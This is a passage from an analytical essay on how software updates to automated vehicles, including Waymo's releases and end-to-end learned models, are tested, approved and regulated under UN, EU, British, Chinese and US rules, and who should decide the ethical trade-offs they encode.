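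### Crash comparisons that pool many releases

Published crash statistics combine data from all software releases. Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five areas through June 2026, and compares the results with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
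| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were also in far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (7, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers) and cyclists (9, compared with about 65). These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

These differences are large and would be hard to explain away. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has not driven enough on freeways yet. Its analysts raised the injury figures for human drivers to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, and weighted them towards the districts where Waymo drives most. The table has no separate row for deaths because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

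One possible objection is that Waymo's injury crashes have fallen partly because many of its cars are empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes, which answers most of the objection.

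An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar overall conclusion with different methods. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes how researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

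The size of the benefit depends on the method and the place. In San Francisco, the institute found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo's page shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and years, so both may be right. In the institute's small Austin sample, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

The main limit of all these figures for testing a new release is that they pool miles from different versions. Suppose one release drove 24 million of the 271.3 million miles and had twice the usual rate of injury crashes. Waymo's published reduction would slip from 82% to about 81%, and nobody would notice. Waymo defends pooling by arguing that splitting the data weakens the statistics, that researchers have long pooled different versions of automatic braking, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. It also presents the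 comparison as a check after deployment, and uses other methods to decide whether a new release is ready. The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's way of producing releases has worked so far, but much weaker evidence about the next release.

### Scenarios, recordings and simulation

Developers cannot collect enough road miles in time to judge a new version, so they rely on tests made up mostly of difficult situations. A scenario library is a collection of these situations, each with values that engineers can vary. For the car behind the cyclist, the values might be the cyclist's speed, the distance to an oncoming vehicle, and how far the cyclist swerves around a pothole. Six values with ten settings each produce a million combinations, so developers have to choose a sample.

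*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes judging test results in two steps. The tester first applies fixed rules, and software that breaks any of them fails, however well it performs otherwise. If the software passes, the tester estimates how likely and how severe its remaining failures are and compares that risk with a tolerable level. This order suits ethical decisions because good average performance can't make up for unacceptable behavior.

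Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the danger. In each scenario, another road user creates a conflict, and Waymo scores the software on whether it avoids a crash and how severe any injury would be. Favarò and colleagues explain that the pass mark applies to a group of scenarios as a whole, so a release can do worse than the modeled driver in some of them and still pass.

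In earlier work cited on its safety page, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but the crashes involved mistakes made by human drivers. They would not have included a car that stops correctly for a school bus and then drives on because its software has calculated that the car is in the way.

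Recordings from the fleet help fill that gap. In a replay test, the developer feeds old sensor data to the new release and compares its output with what was there. Replay works well for testing perception. If the old release detected 100,000 cyclists in the recordings, engineers can check whether the new one detects them all and look at each one it misses. Replay is much weaker as a test of manoeuvres, since recorded road users cannot react to what the new release does. To predict the new release's collision rate, Waymo therefore simulates how near misses from past driving would have turned out with it.

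A simulation can estimate a risk that would take decades to measure on the road. Suppose a cyclist swerves suddenly in one of every 10,000 passes, and the new version hits the cyclist in 1% of simulated swerves. The estimated risk is one collision per million passes. Simulating 100,000 swerves would produce about 1,000 collisions, enough to estimate the 1% quite precisely. But the swerve rate comes from road data. If swerves are three times as common as the developer thinks, the true risk is three times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error.

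The simulator needs testing too. Engineers can run the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and compare braking distances or sensor readings. They can also compare the simulator's predictions with what happens after release, but this check is imprecise for rare events. If the simulator predicts 16 injury crashes and 16 occur, the true average could still be anywhere from about 9 to 26. Passing distances and hard braking can be recorded thousands of times a week, which allows a much closer comparison, but a simulator that predicts them accurately may still be wrong about collisions.

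Updating the software makes this harder. Recordings of how cyclists behave near an automated car come from earlier releases. If those releases always left 1.5 metres, the developer has little evidence of how cyclists react when a car leaves only 1 metre. Simulating a new release that passes closer means using the simulator under conditions in which nobody has checked it, and these are the cases where the ethical question is most pressing. The UN's draft rules on automated driving may help. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in June would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

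Track tests use a real car, real tyres and a dummy cyclist, so they avoid most doubts about realism. But they are slow, and the earlier formula applies to them too. Sixty successful runs in a row show only that the failure rate in the tested situation is probably below 5%, and it takes 300 to lower that limit to 1%. Tracks are therefore better for checking a simulator or confirming a few critical manoeuvres than for estimating how safe a release is overall.

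### How Waymo approves a release

No company has publicly described its approval process more fully than Waymo, though Waymo (2025) notes that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for approval. Six concern how the cars are likely to drive: avoiding collisions in set scenarios, predicted collision rates, needless stops and delays, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near vulnerable road users, and performance in situations with a high potential for injury. The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verifying technical requirements, handling bugs, managing remaining risks, and monitoring in the field.

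Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets beforehand, which makes it harder to change them after seeing the results. No criterion automatically takes priority over the others, and the committee combines them by judgement because nobody yet has a sound way to add up such different risks. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues report that this has happened.

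The board decides whether and how to deploy a release. It can rule out driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's miles, divide those miles among cities, and set a timetable for releasing the software in stages. During the staged release, which is the final test and the first to involve the public, Waymo checks whether the cars perform as expected from earlier tests.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) had earlier set out the safety case behind this process. The case is that the approval process is sound, so any release that properly passes through it will be acceptably safe. This is a sensible approach for software that changes often, since nobody could write a new safety case from scratch every few weeks. But a blind spot in the process can affect one release after another. The school-bus release came out three months after the twelve criteria,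 which already included success rates per encounter for important traffic rules.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing which measures to use. Until then, outsiders can see that Waymo checks how its cars behave near cyclists, but not how much worse a release could perform near them and still be approved.

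### Testing who bears the risk

An ethical test would have to estimate the risk that a release imposes on each group of road users (the car's passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians), in addition to checking whether total harm has gone down. It would then compare each group's risk with the risk from the previous release and from human drivers.

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives a reason for doing both. Its rule 2 permits automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission calls "a positive balance of risks". A release could meet this requirement while making cyclists worse off. Rule 9 adds that people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not. Nobody can check compliance with rule 9 from total harm alone. Official rules have so far focused mainly on total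 harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN and EU rules it examined take human driving as their baseline, and that it remains unclear how to assess aspects beyond net accident statistics.

A rough breakdown of Waymo's airbag crashes by vehicle shows that people in both the Waymo car and other vehicles are safer than with human drivers, but those in the Waymo car have gained more. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in the Waymo car itself were 95% less frequent than for human drivers. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those in which airbags deployed only in someone else's vehicle. Waymo had 0.24 of these per million miles and human drivers had 0.55, a reduction of about 56%.

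This does not show that the software puts its own passengers first. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the insurance institute's findings, reports in its abstract that automated cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle. When one car hits another from behind, often only the striking car's airbags deploy. Public data cannot settle whether the software favors its passengers, because the federal crash reports list only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt in each vehicle. A developer has that information, or could obtain much of it, and could publish it for each group.

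The choice of denominator matters as much. If a company expands into suburbs where its cars meet half as many cyclists per mile, its cyclist injuries per mile will be about half as high there, even if each pass is as dangerous as before. An ethical test should measure risk per encounter, for example per thousand cyclists overtaken. It should also record near misses and the clearance and speed of each pass.

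Waymo's criterion for vulnerable road users comes closest to such a test. It combines notable events from all the other criteria with the number of encounters and compares them with targets that depend on the context. But it puts pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists in one category, and its summary is qualitative. A release that gave pedestrians more room by giving cyclists less might look unchanged unless someone examined the groups separately.

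Some ethical requirements allow a stricter test. The Commission prohibits distinctions by age or sex, and engineers can check for these by running the same simulated emergency twice, changing only the pedestrian's appearance. If the car brakes later in one run, the release has a fault, whatever its average performance. The cause may well be less reliable detection of children rather than a preference in the planner, but the danger to the child is the same.

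For the other comparisons, someone has to set the pass mark, preferably before the results are known. For example, they would have to decide whether a release may raise the risk to cyclists by 2% if it lowers the risk to passengers by 10%.

### A shared catalogue of scenarios

At present, each developer learns mostly from the unexpected situations its own cars meet. If one company's car misreads a fire scene, other companies may have to discover the same problem themselves. In rule 18, the Commission suggested a central catalogue at a neutral body, which could prevent much of this duplication.

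The Commission had in mind a catalogue to which all developers would contribute and which would lead to common acceptance tests, but no such catalogue appears to exist. Universities, testing organisations and industry projects maintain scenario databases, but participation is generally voluntary. The closest thing to a compulsory collection in the United States is the federal database of crash reports, which NHTSA set up in 2021 mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Companies have to report crashes to it, but not how many miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers had to discard hundreds of redundant records before they could use the data, and the institute's president considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. A crash report is also not enough to build a test, because engineers would need the positions and speeds of everyone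 involved to reconstruct the event. Companies mostly keep their records of near misses to themselves, although engineers could learn just as much from them.

If developers knew every scenario in the catalogue in advance, they could train on them, and a release might pass them all without driving any better elsewhere. The neutral body would therefore have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly, which would require a steady supply of new incidents from the road. It would also need to record how common each situation is, since companies will naturally submit the events that surprised them. A close pass that surprises only the cyclist could easily be missing from the catalogue, so cyclists' organisations and cities should be able to contribute scenarios as well.

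## Legal approval of a system that keeps changing

A developer may need legal approval to install a new release, even after it passes the developer's own tests. The European Union, Japan and South Korea require type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale and the approval covers every vehicle that conforms to it. This works well for a headlamp or a brake, because the authority tests a few examples and the manufacturer undertakes to build the rest the same way. It suits driving software less well, because after a few releases the cars on the road may behave differently from the one the authority tested, even if they all behave like each other.

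An authority can examine each new version of the software, or it can examine how the developer produces versions and trust the result. If a retrained model leaves cyclists less room, an authority that examines each version has a chance to object before its release. An authority that examines only the process relies on the developer to notice the change and consider it a problem.

### An update under UN Regulation 156

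In the countries that apply it, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to run a software update management system, a set of documented procedures for preparing and delivering updates. The European Union wants manufacturers to have one because an update to one part of a car can affect other parts that are already approved.

Suppose an approved release leaves 1.9 metres when passing cyclists in town, and a retrained one leaves 1.6. Both distances are legal in Germany. The developer first does an impact assessment to identify the cars that will get the update and the approved systems it could affect. For example, new planning software might brake harder and more often, and the brakes have their own approval. The developer then decides whether the update changes any characteristic on which an approval rests.

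The developer can install a release without going back to the authority unless the release affects the existing approval. In that case, the authority has to agree first. It may extend the approval, perhaps after new tests, or require a new one.

The approved software then gets a new identification number. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, describes such a number as an identifier the manufacturer defines for the software relevant to the approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the developer needs one for every approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no updates for that system, so a single car may carry several. The developer also keeps records of the old and new versions, the cars concerned and the reasoning behind the assessment. An inspector can compare a car's number with those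 records, but cannot tell from the number alone that the car now passes cyclists 30 centimetres closer.

Much therefore depends on whether the developer decides that an approved characteristic has changed. If the approval documents give a typical passing distance of 1.9 metres, a drop to 1.6 metres is clearly a change. If they state only that the car keeps a safe distance, the developer can conclude in good faith that 1.6 metres is also safe and that nothing relevant has changed. The more behaviour the documents describe in figures, the more changes go back to the authority for review. Written specification is thus useful even for a fully learned model. The developer has to declare the distance and measure it again after each retraining, but does not have to program it.

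An impact assessment also covers only the effects somebody thinks of. An engineer listing the functions at risk from Waymo's August 2025 prediction update could easily have left out stopping for school buses.

### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas in Europe an authority must test and approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. US federal safety standards are binding and must by law be specific and objective. But as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems is in force. A developer therefore doesn't need federal approval to change how much room its cars leave a cyclist, though NHTSA can step in afterwards if the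 new behaviour amounts to a safety defect.

Updates reach cars faster when they don't need prior approval. Waymo began installing its first school-bus correction on 5 November 2025, six days after deciding to make one. If the correction had then needed an eight-week approval, the first car would have received it on 31 December. A type-approval authority could make an exception for urgent repairs, and a pause in service would protect children in the meantime, but a slow approval process still delays good updates as well as bad ones.

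Relying on recall means that people encounter a fault before it is corrected. Recall works best for faults that leave clear evidence, such as a traffic citation or a video of a car passing a stopped school bus. An update that makes a fleet pass cyclists 30 centimetres closer leaves very little evidence. If every pass is legal, there may be no defect to recall, even though the update has shifted risk onto cyclists.

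The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that U.S. Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving vehicles and replace the current state-by-state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley. NHTSA's planned guidance may include chapters on safety cases and on improvements after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but developers will not have to follow it.

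### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS). The texts share most of their technical content but differ in legal effect.

UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Inside Global Tech explains that such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. An approval from the Netherlands could therefore be valid in Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs records that eleven countries and the EU voted for it, among them the United States and China, while Albania,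 Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that finds it cannot adopt such a text should give the forum its reasons in writing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

In early December 2026, no authority could yet approve a car under Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July that gives member countries six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027, though countries that agree with it can still choose not to apply it from that date. Some news reports were therefore wrong about Regulation 185 when they suggested that the new rules would all take effect within weeks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*,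 for instance, put entry into force roughly one month away.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a pass mark.

A safety management system is how a company controls safety, from development to cars already on the road. Both employees and outsiders audit it regularly. An auditor looking at a retrained model might ask who checked the new recordings, who can stop a release, and whether complaints from cyclists reach the engineers.

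The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. One of its claims might be that the car overtakes cyclists safely, supported by simulations, track tests and road data. This evidence comes from particular versions of the software, so after every retraining the developer has to work out which parts of the argument still hold.

In-service monitoring means collecting safety data from cars in use. The manufacturer investigates what went wrong, reports safety-relevant events to the authority and uses the findings to revise its list of hazards. Cars must also carry a data recorder whose contents investigators can retrieve in a standard format.

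The texts are much less definite about how the car should drive. Sidley quotes requirements from the draft of Regulation 26, including that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that in an unavoidable collision the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". There are no numerical performance requirements. "Severity" can mean the total harm, the worst single injury or the harm to the least protected person, so two developers could both meet these requirements even if only one counted a cyclist's injury double. The rules require developers to argue that their cars are safe, but let them decide most of how to distribute the remaining risk.

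Definitions can matter as much as requirements, because they can settle whose risk a developer has to consider. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working party found animals already in the draft, which lists their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts raised a reasonable concern about the wording, asking whether it would require cars to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

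The drafting is also unfinished. In September 2026 British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, so a developer could have a duty that nobody checks. They also listed assessments that correspond to no requirement. The forum is preparing guidance to help authorities interpret both texts in the same way, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date.

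### European, British and Chinese rules

In 2022, ahead of the UN, the EU adopted a regulation that allows type approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking themselves. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and report data from cars in use. They must also describe, in the form they submit, how they determined the system's logic, which is easier to do for a written rulebook than for a trained network.

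The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. Suppose human drivers cause 10 injuries per million trips, 6 to people in the car and 4 to people outside it. An approved release causes 3 injuries, 2 inside the car and 1 outside, and an update to it causes 6, 1 inside and 5 outside. The update doubles total injuries and leaves people outside the car worse off than they were with human drivers, but an authority that applied only this definition would have no reason to refuse it, because the overall total is still below 10.

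It is also unclear when a retrained car becomes a different type of car. Under the EU definition, vehicles belong to the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects, such as the characteristics and design of the driving system. A network with the same structure but new weights arguably has the same design. Whether it has the same characteristics depends on how much its driving has changed, judged against what the approval documents describe.

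These rules have had limited effect so far because the special scheme for driverless vehicles applies only up to 1,500 registrations of a type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment prepares for unlimited numbers, starting with automated parking, and adds detailed rules for that use. Cars may drive themselves at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles that cross their path. Such an absolute rule is feasible at parking speed but would not be on a country road. Even under these detailed rules, the manufacturer chooses the safety distance, and the authority sets the criteria for passing the tests.

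Britain separates approval of the vehicle from permission for it to drive itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives and for keeping it safe and lawful throughout its use. That responsibility continues after every update, whether or not the update needs a new approval. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to make it easier to deploy self-driving cars in Britain and elsewhere.

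British officials have also raised the possibility of approving an ADS as a separate unit, as authorities already do with lights or tyres. A supplier such as Wayve could then obtain one approval for software that several carmakers install, and authorities would not have to repeat the audit for every model. The officials note that it may be hard to divide the requirements between supplier and carmaker, that one might withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A faulty update could also reach several makes of car at once.

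Since 2021, China's industry ministry has required carmakers to get approval before adding or updating automated driving functions by remote software update. A mandatory national standard for automated driving systems followed on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Under the standard, if a driver fails to take over from the system, the car must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard therefore sets in advance, for every manufacturer, a priority between the people in the car and the traffic behind it.

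### New versions of AI software

The UN working party on automated vehicles took a position on AI updates several years before Regulation 185. In September 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the expert from OICA, the carmakers' association, supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to a type approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, added that developers would have to freeze such software and test it first. The American expert questioned whether AI needed regulation at all. The carmakers agreed with the regulators even though they would bear the cost of the approvals, but a rule that treats a retrained network like any other new version also lets them keep their existing procedures.

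The forum adopted a softer wording in June 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises it as recommending that updates from AI functions not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. The working party had earlier changed the draft's title from "resolution" to "guidance document" because the text was not yet mature. Canada and the European Commission thought the document did not need endorsement. It therefore describes what regulators expect but creates no legal duty.

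The word "significantly" leaves room for gradual change. If retraining narrows the gap a car leaves beside cyclists by a few centimetres per release, an assessor who compares each release only with the one before may never find a reason to resume certification. The assessor would find one after a few releases by comparing them with the version the authority last examined, provided that someone had set a limit on how far the gap could narrow.

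Self-learning in operation has more drastic consequences. Type approval is based on all cars of a type conforming to it, but self-learning is meant to make them differ. According to a more recent summary on GlobalAutoRegs, software in regulated safety systems does not train itself incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the developer has to validate and assess again before a controlled update. If 10,000 cars each adjusted their own driving once a day, they would produce 10,000 new versions daily. None would have gone through an impact assessment, and no identification number would describe more than one car.

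This has much the same effect as rule 18 of the German Ethics Commission, which kept self-learning out of safety-critical functions until there was better evidence. It may not exclude every form of adaptation. A developer could ask for approval of a car that adjusts its passing gap between 1.5 and 2 metres according to how cyclists react. The authority could test both ends of the range, and the adjustment would then be a specified function of one fixed release. A car that changes the weights of its whole driving network would be much harder to approve, because nobody could list beforehand how else its driving might change.

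### The Dutch proposal to audit the process

In October 2026 the Netherlands submitted a different proposal to the UN's group on AI. Each developer would run an AI management system covering how the developer collects and handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars in operation. Authorities would audit the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid both special AI tests for each product and "re-approval of model updates". The proposal builds on existing industry standards and on the management systems that the UN already requires for cybersecurity and software updates.

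The case for auditing how developers work is partly practical. If ten developers each issued a release every six weeks, an authority would face about 87 versions a year, or one every four days. It could not repeat much of the testing in that time, and a short track test would reveal little. Auditors can find weaknesses that affect every release, such as a team that lacks the authority to stop a launch, or a simulator whose results nobody checks against real driving. Developers could also repair known faults sooner.

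A good process can still produce a bad release. Waymo's approval procedure would probably have passed an audit, yet Waymo approved the school-bus release under it.

The more serious difficulty for ethical decisions is that a developer can follow an orderly process with almost any set of priorities. A developer could halve the weight the software gives to a cyclist's injury, record the reason, test the new release thoroughly and install it in stages. Every step would satisfy an auditor of change control, even though no public authority had agreed to the new weight.

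The Dutch approach is therefore better suited to updates that correct facts than to updates that change priorities. If a retrained network recognises cargo bikes more reliably, there is little reason to make cyclists wait for a second approval. There is more reason to require one when an update changes the weight given to cyclists relative to passengers. An end-to-end model has no separate weight, so the authority could use measured behaviour instead. The developer would declare the usual passing distance, following distance and estimated risk to each group of road users, and agree a range for each. A release within all the ranges would need only the audited process, and any other release would need approval. Setting the ranges would take political judgement, but this would happen once and in public rather than inside a company every six weeks.

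The Dutch plan was still only a presentation at the end of 2026. The UN's AI group has to submit a formal document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### End-to-end models and the Article 39 exemption

Regulators who set exact limits assume that engineers can make the software keep them. If a regulation requires a car to indicate for at least three seconds before it changes lanes, an engineer working on conventional software can set a timer. An end-to-end model has learned from recordings when to move, and it may wait 3.4 seconds on one occasion and 2.8 on another. The developer can make short waits rarer with more training, but cannot easily guarantee that they never happen. An added layer of written limits could block the early lane changes, but it would also stop the car from moving over quickly when that is safer.

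In their presentation for the Dutch vehicle authority, Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe testing as another obstacle. Traditional tests rely on the same manoeuvre giving the same result each time. On a real track, the light and the position of the dummy cyclist are never quite identical, and small differences in what the cameras record can lead a learned model to take a different path, so one successful run is weak evidence about the next. Gouweleeuw and Mostert conclude that such systems may not meet every requirement of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN rules for driver assistance that entered into force in 2024.

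Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lets a manufacturer apply for approval of new technology of this kind when it is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain why the technology does not fit those rules, describe its effects on safety and the environment, and show with test results that it is at least as safe as the rules require. The authority must grant approval if the application meets all these conditions.

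The Dutch authority first identifies the exemptions the technology needs, then examines the manufacturer's data, studies and test reports. It checks this evidence by examining the simulation tools itself and by testing the car on a test track and on public roads, where the car takes what the presentation calls a "Driving Behaviour Exam". The manufacturer's safety management is also audited. At first the approval covers only one member state. After approval, the manufacturer reports data specific to the exemptions, and it and the authority assess how each software update affects them. The approval also starts a public discussion about changing the rules, so that later manufacturers may not need an exemption.

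Tesla has used this route for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This is a driver-assistance system, so the case is only an indirect precedent for an ADS, but it shows how an authority can deal with a learned model that does not fit a fixed limit. Although the network had learned to drive from recordings, its speed margin, the most disputed part of its behaviour, became a setting that officials could read and change.

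Article 39 has the same weakness as the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, because requiring a car to be at least as safe encourages comparisons of total harm. Officials should ask for separate results for each group of road users, since the rule the car is exempt from may have been written to protect one of those groups.

Japan has asked the UN group on automated driving systems to consider whether end-to-end models need their own requirements. In a presentation of October 2026, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan says these models respond flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on detailed maps. It is also concerned that people can see little of how a model reaches a decision and may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss possible requirements and only then amend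 the rules.

This order is careful but slow. Under the group's new mandate, intermediate drafts are expected by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A developer with a six-week cycle would issue about 18 releases before the final drafts were due. Until then, authorities will have to judge end-to-end models under general rules or grant exemptions.

### Evidence that arrives after approval

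All these systems now rely on monitoring cars in use, so some of the evidence about a release arrives only after it is on public roads. One could object that approval now extends the experiment to public streets instead of ending it, and that cyclists and pedestrians take part without having agreed to.

The UN rules require the manufacturer to show before approval, through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. Monitoring after approval is meant to find what those tests missed. This reasoning is persuasive for the first version of a car, because no feasible amount of test driving could measure its death rate beforehand, and keeping a safer car off the road would also lead to deaths.

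How well an approval covers later versions depends on who reviews the updates. If the authority reviewed only the original release and the cars now run its tenth successor, the evidence gathered before approval describes software no longer in use. The public then relies on the developer's own tests and on monitoring. That may be acceptable for small changes, but deciding which changes count as small then becomes one of the most important decisions in the procedure.

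Authorities can limit the number of people exposed while they wait for evidence, either by capping registrations, as the EU does, or by starting with approval in a single country. Authorities can also make sure that companies learn from each other's bad experiences. A new UN task force on exchanging information about traffic scenarios will first meet on 17 December 2026, and could move towards the shared catalogue that the German Ethics Commission wanted.

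Monitoring will still miss some ethical changes if manufacturers report only notable events. For example, to see that a fleet has begun to pass cyclists more closely, an authority would need routine figures on passing distances for every release and for the version it originally approved.

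## Who decides on changes and who answers for them

Suppose those figures showed an authority that cars running a new release pass 30 centimetres closer to cyclists because the developer halved the weight the software gives to a cyclist's injury. The authority would know what had changed, but not whether the developer had any right to change it. The car's owner, the legislature and the public could also claim a say.

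### Developers, owners and legislatures

The developer's claim to decide on changes is mainly practical, since the developer has the data and can act within days. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) rejects that claim for matters of life and death. Kirchmair argues that companies and private individuals may not decide who lives, except in emergencies such as a threat to their own lives, and that writing software does not give them that power. The paper cites a Mercedes representative who said the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, likewise argue that companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle such questions where ethics gives no clear answer.

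This is convincing for the weight given to a cyclist's injury, but it can't extend to every number in the software, because thousands of thresholds affect who bears a risk and no parliament could vote on them all. A parliament could set the few values that express how much each person's safety counts, and leave developers to show that the rest of the software is consistent with them.

*Ethical autonomous vehicles* (Saarinen, 2024) describes a dispute over whether owners should choose their cars' ethical settings. Contissa and colleagues favour adjustable settings because they would make the cars more attractive, and faster adoption would make traffic safer. Gogoll and Müller want one mandatory setting because individual choice leads to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a selfish setting spares an owner 1 injury per million trips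 but causes 2 among other owners. Each owner gains by choosing it, but if all do, each avoids 1 injury and suffers 2. Cyclists have no setting to choose, so selfish settings can only harm them. The adoption argument is also weak for robotaxis, since their passengers don't buy the car.

### Published rules and secret parameters

The democratic case for written rules is that people can debate them before the rules bind anyone, but this works only if the company publishes them. If it keeps the weights in those rules secret, outsiders know no more than they would about a neural network, though in both cases they can still measure what the cars do. If passing distances on a street have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, a cyclists' group that measured 150 passes under each of two software releases would detect a 10-centimetre drop in the average distance about four times in five.

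Such an audit is useful, but it happens after the release has put people at risk, and it reveals little about emergencies that an observer may never see. Written rules therefore have an advantage, provided that someone makes companies publish them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving asked in rule 12 that guidance for programming the cars be as transparent as possible, communicated in public and reviewed by an independent body.

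Companies can object that openness helps attackers, and Kriebitz and colleagues warn that hackers often rely on public information. That is a good reason to keep details of sensors and communication links confidential, but an attacker could do little with the weight the software gives to a cyclist's injury. Someone might exploit the knowledge that a car always gives way, but anyone can learn this by seeing how the car reacts to a pedestrian.

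### Decisions made for a person by others

In section 1.3 of its report, the Commission raised an objection that applies to legislatures as much as to companies. A car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could steer over the cliff and die, or stay on the road and risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine would have to make that choice. Even if most people thought the choice was right, an outsider would still be deciding whether this driver dies, in general terms and without knowing the actual situation. The Commission concluded that people would no longer decide for themselves in matters of life and death, and it feared a paternalistic state that prescribed the "correct" choice.

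If the software learns from recordings, other people still help to decide for the driver. Its response to the children would depend on what strangers did in other emergencies, which recordings the developer kept and which outcomes the developer rewarded. Possibly none of these people thought about cliffs or children. Learning only makes it harder to see who decided. Some may find it a comfort that nobody ordered a particular death, but the victim's family would have nobody who could give a reason for it.

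The objection is strongest for the driver. The children already have no choice, because the driver decides for them, and cyclists depend on a stranger's judgement whenever a car overtakes. Automation replaces that stranger's decision in the moment with one made in advance, which people outside the car have at least a chance to influence. A developer could also give occupants back some choice by letting them accept more risk for the sake of others, but not less.

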